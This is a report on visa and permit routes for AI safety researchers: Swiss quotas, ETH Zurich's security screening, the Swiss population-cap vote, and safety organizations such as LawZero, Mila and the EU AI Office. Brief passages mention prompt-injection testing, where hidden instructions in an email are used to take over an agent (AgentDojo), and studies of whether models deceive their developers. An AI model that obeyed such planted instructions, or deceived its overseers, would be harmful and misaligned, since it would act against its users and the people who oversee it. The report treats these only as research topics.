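Switzerland divides its quota between two permits, one for stays of up to a year and one for longer stays. The ordinance that contains the quotas, the Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Zulassung, Aufenthalt und Erwerbstätigkeit* (2007), sets this one-year threshold.

| | Short-stay permit (L) | Residence permit (B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of stay | Up to one year | More than one year |
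| 2026 quota, third-country nationals except the British | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| 2026 quota, British citizens | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| Changing jobs | Only with the canton's permission, in the same profession and sector, if the worker can't reasonably stay in the old job and isn't to blame | Usually free, unless the permit is tied to a particular job |
| Family members who want to work | Need an employer to apply for them | Need no separate permit |

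A few extra months of funding can therefore make it much easier to change employers. An engineer with a 12-month contract gets a short-stay permit and has little freedom to switch. With an 18-month contract, the same engineer can get a residence permit and may be free to switch, although the authorities can tie that permit to the job for which they granted it.

Under the Foreign Nationals and Integration Act, third-country nationals normally need ten years in Switzerland to get permanent residence, or five if they are well integrated and speak a national language. In Germany, a Blue Card holder with good enough German needs less than two years.

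Jobs lasting up to four months in any 12-month period don't count towards the quota, so this exemption could suit a short research fellowship. The employer must fix the dates and purpose in advance, and the priority rule still applies. Short-term foreign staff should normally make up no more than a quarter of the workforce, so an organization of five people could have only one such fellow at a time.

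### The quota is rarely the obstacle

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, set quotas for 2026 of 8,500 places for third-country nationals and a separate 3,500 for British citizens, according to its *Federal Council leaves third-country quotas for 2026 unchanged* (2025). It introduced the British quota as a transitional measure after Brexit. The government eventually wants to merge the British quota into the main one, according to The Swiss Times' *Quotas for specialists from third countries remain unchanged in 2025* (2024).

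Employers have left places in both quotas unused every year since the British one began.

| Year | Share of main quota used | Share of British quota used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 78% | 24% |
| 2024 | 74% | 21% |
| 2025 | 69% | 22% |

About 2,600 of the 8,500 main places went unused in 2025, according to cash.ch's *Kontingente für Fachleute aus Drittstaaten bleiben 2027 unverändert* (2026), which also reports that the government is keeping the same quotas for 2027. Cantons had used nearly half of the 2026 places by the end of September, compared with about 52 percent a year earlier, according to Blick's *La Suisse maintient ses quotas de permis de travail en 2027* (2026). Some places will therefore probably go unused again in 2026.

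A single canton could still run out, because the federal government gives the cantons only half of the places at the start of the year and keeps the rest in reserve. A canton that needs more can apply to SEM, and research is one of the main grounds for releasing extra places. So a Zurich research group would have a decent case even if Zurich had used up its own share.

Places can go unused even when Swiss permits are hard to get, because the Swiss figures only include people who have already passed the priority, pay and qualification checks. Employers file H-1B registrations, by contrast, before the government examines the candidates. Samuel Wyss, a SEM spokesman quoted in The Local's *Seven things non-EU nationals should know about moving to Switzerland* (2024), said that the main quota had not been full since 2017. He explained that admissions depend on what employers need, and that some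 applicants don't meet the criteria. Other employers presumably never apply because of the priority rule.

These figures cover skilled workers in every occupation. They should be closer to the number of people who arrive than the Blue Card figures are, because a place doesn't count as used if the worker gives up the job or leaves within 90 days of starting. They probably leave out most doctoral students and postdocs, whom Switzerland admits under separate rules.

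### University researchers and Swiss graduates

SEM lists doctoral students and postdocs at recognized Swiss universities among the exceptions to the normal admission requirements. A university can therefore hire a postdoc without proving that no suitable European is available. According to a legal commentary published by Omnilex, these researchers can work full-time or part-time if the work is scientific and within their specialist field, so a postdoc in machine learning couldn't use this exception to take a job at a bank.

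Graduates of Swiss universities can stay for six months to look for a job that matches their qualifications. The employer can then skip the priority rule if the job is of overriding scientific or economic interest. According to a personal blog, viktor-shcherb's *Path to working permits for Swiss graduates*, cantons judge this by asking whether the job uses specialist knowledge from the degree and whether there is a shortage of such workers, so research on AI models has a better chance than general administration.

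Graduates still take up a place in the quota. Parliament asked the government to make it easier for them to stay, and in October 2021 the government proposed exempting them from the quota (State Secretariat for Migration, *Änderung des Ausländer- und Integrationsgesetzes (AIG)*, 2021). The ordinance in force since January 2026 has no such exemption. Thousands of places go unused each year, so the lack of an exemption matters little to graduates at the moment, and the overriding-interest test is a bigger obstacle.

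### Three nationalities, one job offer

Suppose **A**, the engineer, has an 18-month offer from a small safety nonprofit in Zurich. A's treatment depends a great deal on citizenship.

| | Indian | British | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quota | Main quota of 8,500 | Separate quota of 3,500 | None |
| Priority rule | Applies, relaxed for software developers | Applies, relaxed for software developers | Doesn't apply |
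| Final approval | SEM, after the canton | Canton | Not needed for the job |
| Visa | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

If A is German, the nonprofit can hire A much as it would hire a Swiss engineer. If A is Indian, the nonprofit has to show that software developers are scarce, that A has a degree and several years of experience, and that the job serves the Swiss economy. It can meet each of these requirements, but A might wait more than two months because this is its first application.

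A British researcher is only slightly better off than an Indian one. British citizens have a separate quota, but it makes almost no difference in practice because neither quota is full. The British government's guide, *Apply for a canton-specific work permit for Switzerland*, describes a process that ends with the canton's migration office.

A German applicant has the easiest time but is the least likely to need Switzerland, because a German can work in Paris or Amsterdam on the same terms. These differences give a nonprofit a reason to fill its posts with EU citizens. An Indian engineer who cannot get a US or UK visa therefore competes with applicants who require no paperwork from the employer, even for jobs on the shortage list.

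### How B and C would fare

**B**, who has just finished a PhD, does best with a postdoctoral offer from a Swiss university. B avoids the priority rule, and the university will have handled many such applications.

B's position gets worse when the postdoc ends. The six-month search period and the easier rules are for people with a Swiss degree, so B probably can't use them if B's PhD is from Stanford. The EU researcher permit would give B at least nine months to look for work. To join A's nonprofit after the postdoc, B would need a place in the quota and would have to meet the same conditions as A.

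**C**, the independent researcher living on a grant, would have to apply as self-employed, which Swiss law defines as running one's own organization to earn income, at one's own financial risk. C would have to show that the work will have a lasting positive effect on the Swiss labour market, and submit a business plan with a market analysis, staffing plans, and forecasts of turnover and profit. C's chances are poor because C has only a research proposal and a foundation grant.

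C can't avoid the problem by working remotely from Zurich for a foreign employer. Under the ordinance, this counts as employment in Switzerland even if the salary is paid abroad, and SEM requires a permit for unpaid work too. C's best chance is probably a university willing to host C, since SEM's handbook has separate rules for academic guests and scholarship holders. C's partner could also solve the problem by getting a residence permit, because family members of permit holders can become self-employed without applying separately.

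### ETH Zurich's security screening

A university can still turn down a researcher who meets all the government's conditions. In October 2024 ETH Zurich, Switzerland's leading technical university, tightened its security checks on applicants who might gain access to technology with military uses. ETH says it must do this to comply with Swiss law on sanctions and export controls.

The checks apply to people seeking a master's place, doctorate, professorship or guest stay, according to The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich earns criticism for new rules on counterintelligence*. They don't affect students and staff who were already at ETH. A spokesman quoted in T-invariant's *Swiss cross on Russian students* said ETH also has to check employees who may gain access to such technology, so postdocs are presumably covered.

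Country of origin is one of ETH's four criteria, and Swissinfo names Russia, Iran, Syria and China among the countries of concern. AI is one of the fields under scrutiny. Swissinfo reported that ETH's example of a problem case is someone from a sanctioned, military-linked university who wants to take a master's in cybersecurity. Some safety research, such as testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, is uncomfortably close to that field.

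In about a year, ETH reviewed some 1,250 applications under its new screening system and rejected more than 80, or roughly 6 to 7 percent, according to a newspaper report cited by Swissinfo. EPFL, in Lausanne, turned down 48 applicants in 2025. The figures don't separate AI from other fields or researchers from master's applicants, so a Chinese postdoc in machine learning can't treat 6 percent as their own risk. They also leave out people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

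Chinese students said they feared that ETH would stop admitting them, and anonymous posters accusing the university of racism appeared on campus. ETH replied that the rules weren't aimed at Chinese students. EPFL says on its website that no single criterion is enough to exclude an applicant to its master's and PhD programmes (EPFL). Screening by several criteria is less crude than a ban by nationality, but it makes it hard for applicants to judge their chances.

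Suppose B is Chinese and has an informal offer from an ETH professor. If ETH refuses B, there is no job and therefore no permit application. B could try the nearby University of Zurich, which had no comparable policy in late 2024, according to a Bloomberg report published by Swissinfo. That option may not last, because in November 2025 the umbrella body swissuniversities published a report from a working group whose main task is to develop consistent criteria for staff recruitment and student admissions at all Swiss universities.

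Cantons must get approval from SEM, the federal migration office, for residence permits for postdocs and academic guests from countries that SEM considers a higher risk for security or for breaches of the residence rules.

### The vote on a population of 10 million

On 14 June 2026, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to keep the permanent population below 10 million until 2050, by 54.79 percent to 45.21 percent (Donmez, 2026, *Nearly 55% Swiss voters reject 10M population cap initiative*). The right-wing Swiss People's Party had proposed it as a popular initiative, a constitutional amendment that goes to a national vote if 100,000 citizens sign a petition.

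The Swiss rejected a proposal to limit the country's population, now about 9.1 million, to 10 million. It would have required the government and parliament to act, particularly on asylum and family reunification, once the population reached 9.5 million. If the population had stayed above 10 million for two years, Switzerland would have had to end free movement with the EU (Radio Svoboda, *Швейцарцы отвергли предложение ограничить население страны до 10 млн*, 2026).

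Supporters of the cap argued that rapid population growth was overloading housing, transport and public services. Official forecasts put the population at 10.5 million by 2055, mainly because of migration, and 45 percent of voters backed the cap. The government and parliament replied that Switzerland needs foreign workers to fill jobs and support its social security system, and warned of a breach with the EU. Warnings of Brexit-style economic damage discouraged support, according to the South China Morning Post's *Swiss voters reject right-wing plan to cap population at 10 million* (2026).

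For research employers, the cap's largest risk was that it would make Europeans harder to hire. Net migration from EU and EFTA countries was 50,900 in 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Number of EU nationals in Switzerland fell in 2025* (2026), while employers used only about 5,900 places in the main third-country quota. Without free movement, a German postdoc or engineer might have needed a permit much like an Indian's. Switzerland would still have been free to admit the researchers it wanted, but employers would have had to make a case for people they can now hire without approval.

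Researchers from outside Europe who cannot get US or UK visas might have lost out sooner, because the Federal Council sets the third-country quota every year by ordinance and could have cut it without renegotiating a treaty. The quota is so small that cutting it would have done little to slow population growth, but a cut would have been a quick way to show that the government was acting.

The result left the permit rules unchanged. In the city of Zurich, where ETH is based, 75.9 percent voted against the cap, as did 75.6 percent in Lausanne, the nearest city to EPFL, according to IamExpat's *SVP’s “No 10 million Switzerland!” initiative fails in referendum vote* (2026). Most rural areas voted for it.

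The Swiss may soon vote again on relations with the EU, because the government has decided to put a new package of agreements to a referendum if enough citizens request one. The government of the Canton of Fribourg considers the agreements essential for Switzerland to take part in European research programmes. Rejecting them could affect the grants that pay for posts like B's, even if the permit rules stayed the same.

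## AI safety researchers and organizations that settled in Canada, Switzerland and the EU

Immigration statistics don't identify safety researchers, so the best way to see whether Canada, Switzerland and the EU have attracted any is to look at individual organizations and people. People who already lived in these places founded most of the better-known safety organizations there. Other researchers moved for a university job, often to a country where they had studied, and a few organizations left for London. None of the researchers discussed below seems to have said publicly that they moved because they couldn't get a US or UK visa.

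| Group | Main cases |
| --- | --- |
| Built by people already there | LawZero in Montreal, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CeSIA in Paris, the core of the EU AI Office |
| Moved for a job or other reasons | David Krueger to Montreal, Florian Tramèr to Zurich, three group leaders in Tübingen, Jan Kulveit to Prague |
| Moved because of a visa | No confirmed case in safety research |
| Moved away to the US or UK | The Center on Long-Term Risk, Pivotal's research fellowship, Gillian Hadfield |

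A case belongs in the visa row only if the person or the employer has said that visa trouble caused the move, not merely because of the person's nationality.

### LawZero in Montreal

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is probably the largest independent safety organization in the three destinations. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, launched it in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) explains that commercial chatbots imitate people, whereas Scientist AI learns from statements known to be true or false. It is supposed to give honest answers without having goals of its own. LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail that companies can attach to their models.

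LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, also founded Mila, Montreal's AI research institute. LawZero (2025) says the project began at Mila, which has been its operating partner since then. LawZero's office is on the second floor of Mila's building.

Much of LawZero's early money came from abroad. It started with nearly US$30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and three US organizations: Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. American donors were therefore willing to fund safety research in Canada, at least when someone as well known as Bengio led it.

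In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million more. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The money will pay for computing as well as staff, so we can't work out how many researchers it will support.

LawZero (2026) says the new funding will also let it open an office in Berlin. This could help researchers from outside both Canada and the EU, because if a Canadian permit took too long, LawZero could try to hire the same person in Berlin on a Blue Card.

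LawZero has grown quickly in percentage terms but is still small. The June 2026 figure and the year-end target come from LawZero (2026), an announcement about a machine-learning conference, and the figures for all staff come from Patriquin.

| Date | Researchers | All staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Over 15 | |
| June 2026 | About 25 | |
| July 2026 | | About 40 |
| Target for the end of 2026 | About 70 | |
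| Target for mid-2027 | | 100 |

LawZero's research team grew by about ten people in its first year. To reach 70 by December 2026, LawZero would have had to hire about 45 more in six months. It set that target before the government funding was public. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin that he could see the staff growing to well over 300 in later years, which would make Montreal a much bigger centre for safety research.

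Many of the researchers have connections to Mila, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Jean-Pierre Falet, for example, qualified as a doctor at McGill and has been doing a computer science PhD under Bengio while working at LawZero, according to *Jean-Pierre Falet*, his profile on the website of MATS, a safety research training programme.

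The senior staff are also largely local. LawZero appointed Philippe Beaudoin, who co-founded the Quebec company Element AI in 2016, as a senior research director. Ramadori used to run BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that makes building management software, and *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab* (Hemmadi, 2025) calls him an influential figure in the city's AI scene. Catherine Saine, the vice-president of operations, came from Mila.

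However, researchers connected to Mila didn't necessarily grow up in Canada. Mila has more than 1,500 machine-learning researchers, only some of whom work on safety, and it attracts students from many countries. One of those students may have chosen Montreal years ago because it was easier to stay in Canada than in the US after graduating, but would look like a local hire on LawZero's staff list today.

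LawZero recruits abroad. It sent seven researchers to the conference in Seoul in July 2026, partly to meet possible candidates, and the duties in its advert for a *Technical Recruiter* include researching the local and international job markets. Its advert for a *Senior ML Research Scientist* in Montreal lists health insurance, at least 20 days of holiday and pension contributions, but not visa sponsorship or help with moving. LawZero may still offer both, since many employers discuss them only with candidates they want to hire.

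The senior job requires an advanced degree and three to five years of deep learning research experience. **A**, the engineer, might qualify after several years at a large AI company. A should ask early whether LawZero will handle the Quebec and federal paperwork. **B**, who has just finished a PhD, would probably be better off applying for a more junior post or a postdoc at Mila.

### David Krueger's return from Cambridge

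David Krueger, who works on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, is the clearest example of a safety researcher moving from the UK to Canada. He left the University of Cambridge for the Université de Montréal and Mila in 2024. According to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, he had been an assistant professor at Cambridge and a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

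Krueger had done his graduate studies at the same university and at Mila, where he worked with Bengio, among others, according to Mila's *Portrait de David Scott Krueger*. He trained there from 2013 to 2021, far longer than he spent in Cambridge.

CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, gave David Krueger one of its AI chairs in 2025. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* lists alignment, safety and ethics as the focus of his work. The appointment came after his move, so it isn't strong evidence that the chair attracted him, although universities may well discuss such funding with candidates before they accept.

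A professorship among former colleagues is enough to explain Krueger's move, and neither CIFAR nor Mila mentions visa trouble in its profile of him. He therefore belongs with the people who moved for a job or other reasons. His case shows that Montreal can attract an established safety researcher from near one of the main hubs, although it helped that he had lived there before.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

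The federal government announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024 (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The institute is part of the federal innovation department (The Logic) and started with C$50 million over five years (Law360, *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The C$150 million promised to LawZero is three times as much.

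The Canadian AI Safety Institute runs projects for the government, such as joint tests of AI models with other countries, and funds outside researchers through CIFAR, according to its official page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) puts the research programme at C$27 million. If that comes out of the institute's original C$50 million budget, more than half of the budget goes to research rather than to running the institute.

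The individual grants have been fairly small. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million through the programme in 2025. Ten of the projects, announced in June 2025, cover topics such as misinformation and trustworthy models (Government of Canada, *Question Period Note*).

In February 2026 CIFAR added C$1 million for four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, an international research initiative led by the UK. Each project can receive up to C$165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). That could pay for a postdoc like B, and it lets a researcher in Canada join a UK-led programme without a UK visa.

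These grants mostly help people who already have a research post. **C**, the independent researcher, would probably need to apply with a university or institute, and the grant would not give C permission to live in Canada. A list of grant winners doesn't show whether any of them moved to Canada for the funding.

The government has since increased its support. Its June 2026 AI strategy included C$50 million for the safety institute and about 70 more CIFAR research chairs (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon announced another C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

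The chairs could bring in more safety researchers than the grants, because a chair supports a professor who can hire postdocs and doctoral students. But the chairs cover AI as a whole, so 70 new chairs might add very few people to AI safety unless universities use some of them for safety researchers like Krueger.

### Toronto's arrivals and departures

Toronto has several university groups that work on safety, but no organization as prominent as LawZero. The University of Toronto established the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in 2019 after a C$100 million donation, part of which paid for a new building. The institute studies technology's effects on society, so AI safety is only part of its work.

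Gillian Hadfield, the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, has left for the US, where she is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. She has kept a connection to Toronto through Rebekah Gelpí, a postdoc at both Johns Hopkins and the institute, according to The Normativity Lab, Hadfield's research group. A similar joint position might suit a researcher who can live in Canada but not the US, if the American university lets them work remotely.

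David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, returned to Canada after a sabbatical in the US at the AI company Anthropic, where he led a team that tested models for signs of misalignment. Zhijing Jin, whose work includes the safety of AI systems that interact with each other, joined the university in 2025 after doctoral research in Tübingen and Zurich. Canada therefore gained her from the EU and Switzerland rather than from the US or UK.

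The Logic reports that many Canadian AI researchers have gone to Silicon Valley for higher pay, and that the AI boom has accelerated this. Hugo Larochelle, who opened Google's Montreal AI research office in 2016 and is now Mila's scientific director, told The Logic that Google, Meta and other companies had also brought researchers to Montreal or helped keep them there.

Chris Olah, a well-known Canadian safety researcher, built his career in the US. He dropped out of the University of Toronto after a year, worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. Anthropic's C$10 million commitment is largely credits for its Claude models. The credits may help researchers already in Canada but are unlikely to make anyone move there.

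### Florian Tramèr and Zurich's company offices

Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich is probably the best-known safety-related research group in Switzerland. Tramèr studied at EPFL in Lausanne, did his doctorate at Stanford and joined ETH as an assistant professor in 2022. Like Krueger, he took a university job in a country where he had studied.

His group looks for ways to manipulate AI systems or extract private data from them. One project, AgentDojo, tests whether an attacker can take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Some of this work is ordinary computer security, but it counts as safety research when the aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced systems. The group is a natural place for B to look for a postdoc, but B would have to pass ETH's security screening.

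Several leading AI companies also have offices in Zurich, but most of their staff there don't work on safety. Google has had engineers in the city since 2004 and employs several thousand people there. OpenAI announced a Zurich office in December 2024 after hiring three computer vision researchers from Google DeepMind. The three left for Meta in mid-2025. Anthropic also recruited early staff for its Zurich office from Google DeepMind.

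These companies were competing for people who already lived in Zurich, so the new offices aren't evidence that researchers moved to Switzerland. A large employer could still use a Zurich office, like an American company's Canadian office, to employ a safety researcher who can't get an American visa, but companies rarely announce how many people they employ this way.

### Tübingen, Prague and Paris

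Tübingen, Germany, has at least three research groups that work on AI safety. Their leaders all have posts at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Jonas Geiping came in 2023 from a postdoc at the University of Maryland. Maksym Andriushchenko came from EPFL in 2025, and Sahar Abdelnabi came the same year from Microsoft's offices in Cambridge, England.

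Two of the three moved from the US or UK. Both had done their doctorates in Germany, which fits the pattern of people returning to a country they know. The ELLIS Institute has a €100 million private donation and lets young researchers run their own groups, an attractive offer for someone a few years past a PhD, whatever their visa options elsewhere.

Jan Kulveit also returned to his home country, the Czech Republic. He worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched risks to humanity, before founding the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague in 2022. The group, which he leads, studies what happens when many AI systems and people interact. Researchers in Prague can work closely with colleagues in Canada without moving there. In 2025 Kulveit wrote a paper with Krueger in Montreal, Duvenaud in Toronto and others on how people could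 gradually lose influence to AI systems.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris grew out of EffiSciences, a French student organization, in 2024 and had about eight employees at the end of that year. It teaches courses on AI safety and tries to persuade French policymakers to take the risks seriously, so it makes sense for it to be in Paris and employ French speakers. That also makes it a less obvious employer for a researcher who chose France only because they couldn't get a UK visa.

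SaferAI, another French nonprofit, has advertised a research job that can be based in Paris, London or San Francisco. Someone with permission to work in only one of these cities could still apply. This flexibility is more useful to a researcher who cannot get a US or UK visa than the country an organization is from, provided the employer can legally hire where the researcher chooses to work.

### The EU AI Office and its citizenship rule

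The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024, largely from one of its existing departments, to help enforce the EU's AI Act. The Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models and has a unit for AI safety. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

Researchers who aren't citizens of an EU member state normally can't work for EU institutions, because the EU's staff rules require temporary and contract staff to be citizens of one. The Commission can make exceptions, but applicants would be unwise to rely on one.

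A British researcher with a German Blue Card, or even permanent residence in Belgium, still doesn't meet the EU citizenship requirement. An Italian engineer who lost the H-1B lottery can apply straight away, but anyone without EU citizenship would usually have to become a citizen of a member state first, which typically takes at least five years of residence.

Non-EU researchers may be able to contribute to the AI Office's work without joining its staff. The Office pays contractors for some technical work and consults independent experts, and the citizenship rule for staff does not apply to everyone a contractor employs. A might therefore test models for the Office through a private company or nonprofit, but would need a job there and a permit for the country where it is based.

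### Two moves to London

The Center on Long-Term Risk was based in Basel and then Berlin before it moved to London in 2019. It is a research organization that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, particularly from conflict between advanced AI systems. It said it moved to attract and keep staff more easily and to work with researchers in London and Oxford (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

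Visas are unlikely to explain the organization's move from Berlin to London. The UK was still in the EU in 2019, and free movement continued until the end of 2020, so EU citizens on the team could move without a permit. The organization also had no obvious financial reason to leave. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* notes that it lost free office space and that London was much more expensive than Berlin.

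The organization budgeted $994,000 for 2020, or about $134,000 for each of its expected 7.4 full-time positions. Six people initially planned to work from the new office, and the whole team had grown to about 10 full-time equivalents by late 2020. Some supporters complained about the move and thought the organization hadn't considered it carefully. In response, it published more of its reasoning and admitted that it should have communicated the decision better.

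Its workshops suggest that it had less contact with researchers from leading institutes in Berlin. In March 2019 it held a workshop there for junior researchers. Two months later it held another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 researchers, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading institutes. For 2020 it planned workshops near London and in the Bay Area, but mentioned none in Berlin.

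After a review of successful research groups, it had also decided to bring its own staff closer together, and it expected some of its remote researchers to join the London office the following year. This was a reason to share an office, not to choose London in particular, but the other employers and researchers nearby probably made it easier to ask people to move there.

Pivotal Research made a similar decision about its fellowship five years later. It began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, which ran a summer research programme in Switzerland. In 2024 it changed its name and held the fellowship in London. Replying to a question on an online forum, it said the rest of the organization had not moved.

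Pivotal said the main reason was that few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and pandemics. It wanted fellows to spend the summer among researchers at places such as the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace. Access to mentors mattered less because Pivotal expected most meetings to be online.

Pivotal also doubted that it could build a new hub by running fellowships, because they last only a few weeks and most participants leave afterwards. Cities that hope to attract safety researchers with short programmes also need somewhere for them to work when the programmes end. Pivotal still saw value in supporting projects outside the established hubs and was considering some for the future.

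If anything, Pivotal's move from Switzerland to London made immigration harder. A German fellow could have joined a Swiss programme with very little paperwork but, after Brexit, had to check what British rules allowed. Pivotal evidently thought London's research community was worth the trouble.

The fellowship was still in London in early 2026. Harvard FAS Career Services advertised the fellowship's seventh cohort as a nine-week programme with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, plus support for travel, accommodation and computing. It would suit C as a chance to find collaborators, but it doesn't give C a way to stay in the UK.

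Open Philanthropy, a major funder, supported the programme both before and after it moved from Switzerland to London. It recommended two grants totaling $286,500 for the Swiss fellowship, and later one of £663,000 for Pivotal's fellowships. The amounts may cover different periods and numbers of fellows, so they don't show that the move brought in more money.

People have also moved for similar opportunities without bringing an existing organization. Marius Hobbhahn, who did his doctoral research in Tübingen, co-founded Apollo Research in London in 2023, so the organization and its jobs went to the UK rather than Germany. Apollo tests whether advanced models deceive their developers.

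### The missing visa cases

The closest well-known example of a visa-driven move is that of Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI. In April 2025 Chen, who had lived in the US for 12 years, announced that the US had refused a green card application, and planned to work remotely from Vancouver while trying to resolve the problem. Chen had worked on GPT-4.5 rather than specifically on safety and, as a Canadian citizen, didn't need the permits that an Indian or British colleague would have needed in Canada.

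A safety researcher could also work remotely from Canada if their company allowed it and they had the right to live there. Chen's case shows why we can't infer where someone lives from their employer.

Some safety researchers probably moved because of visa problems but never said so in public. People may not want to disclose a refusal, especially if they plan to apply again. Organizations announcing a new hire usually describe the person's work rather than their immigration history. Someone who chose a PhD in Montreal or Zurich because they expected trouble with a US visa may never have applied for one, so they would have no refusal to report.

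Still, the number is unlikely to be large, because the organizations that could have hired these people are small. Even if a quarter of LawZero's staff in July 2026 had come to Montreal because of US or UK visa problems, that would be about ten people, and there is no evidence that a quarter did.

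## Why the US and the UK remain the main hubs

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. McAleese listed the safety organizations he could find and estimated the number of full-time-equivalent staff at each.

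His list doesn't give locations, but most of the organizations have a well-known base. The table assigns staff to the country where their organization has its headquarters. The last row covers organizations that work mainly remotely or have no obvious base.

| | Technical | Policy and other | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | 349 | 155 | 46% |
| UK | 128 | 146 | 25% |
| EU | 10 | 69 | 7% |
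| China | 10 | 35 | 4% |
| Canada | 25 | 0 | 2% |
| Switzerland | 3 | 10 | 1% |
| Remote or unclear | 79 | 74 | 14% |

The US and UK have 79 percent of technical AI safety staff and 62 percent of non-technical staff. The UK has more than half as many safety workers as the US, with about a fifth of the population. Canada, the EU and Switzerland have 117 safety workers in total, and 50 of them are at the EU AI Office, which rarely hires anyone who isn't an EU citizen.

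An organization's headquarters is a rough guide to where its people live. Google DeepMind counts as British here but has many researchers in California. Fifteen of the 25 people counted for Canada are in David Krueger's group, which McAleese still lists under Cambridge, although Krueger moved to Montreal in 2024.

The number of employers also matters to anyone whose permit depends on having a job. On the technical list, 36 organizations are clearly American and nine are British, though some of these are a professor's group or a single person. Canada and the EU have two each, and Switzerland has one. If the Toronto nonprofit that employs **A**, the engineer, closed, A could run out of safety employers to apply to within a week.

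### What the list misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at UC Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at safety organizations, while many academics do safety work without calling it that. He put his own centre's technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese largely agreed. He had found the organizations with an AI research tool and then looked at their websites.

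Other entries are probably too high. The list has 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Counting only a quarter of them would take about 19 people off the British total.

The technical list omits the professors in Toronto and has no groups at German or Swiss universities, so it also leaves out those in Tübingen and Florian Tramèr's in Zurich. Adding them would raise the totals for Canada, Germany and Switzerland, but American and British universities have unlisted safety researchers too.

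AI safety's recent growth has come mostly from people outside the known safety organizations. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two of the largest machine-learning conferences in 2026, 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organization or funder. A language model picked out the safety papers from their titles and abstracts, so the totals are approximate.

### A different map from publications

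The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts published articles instead of staff. Its figures for 2019 to 2024 make the field look far more spread out.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth over the period | Highly cited articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| UK | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
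| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |

Germany ranks slightly ahead of the UK, and the Technical University of Munich is among the ten most productive organizations in the world. The US still leads comfortably, especially in highly cited articles, where its share is 30 percent.

The two maps differ mainly because ETO defines safety much more broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* highlights research clusters that include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning. The German engineering company Robert Bosch has 93 articles in the data. A Bosch engineer who studies why a driver-assistance system misreads road signs may be doing valuable safety work, but that work isn't aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems.

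ETO also leaves out unpublished work, such as a company's internal tests or advice to a minister, and it counts an article with authors in Toronto and Munich for both Canada and Germany. McAleese's list is therefore the better guide to where safety jobs are. ETO's figures are more useful to **B**, who has just finished a PhD, because they show where B might find a professor in a related subject.

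### Where AI researchers wanted to live in 2019

The best survey of where AI researchers want to move is several years old and covers the whole field. For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them, or 17 percent, answered.

The researchers named the countries they had a more than 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. They also said whether visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research in the country where they lived. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the exact visa figure for China.

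| Country | Non-residents who might move there | Residents who called visas a serious problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US | 58% | 69% |
| UK | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 29% |
| Switzerland | 25% | Between 10% and 18% |
| France | 16% | Between 10% and 18% |
| China | 10% | 16% |

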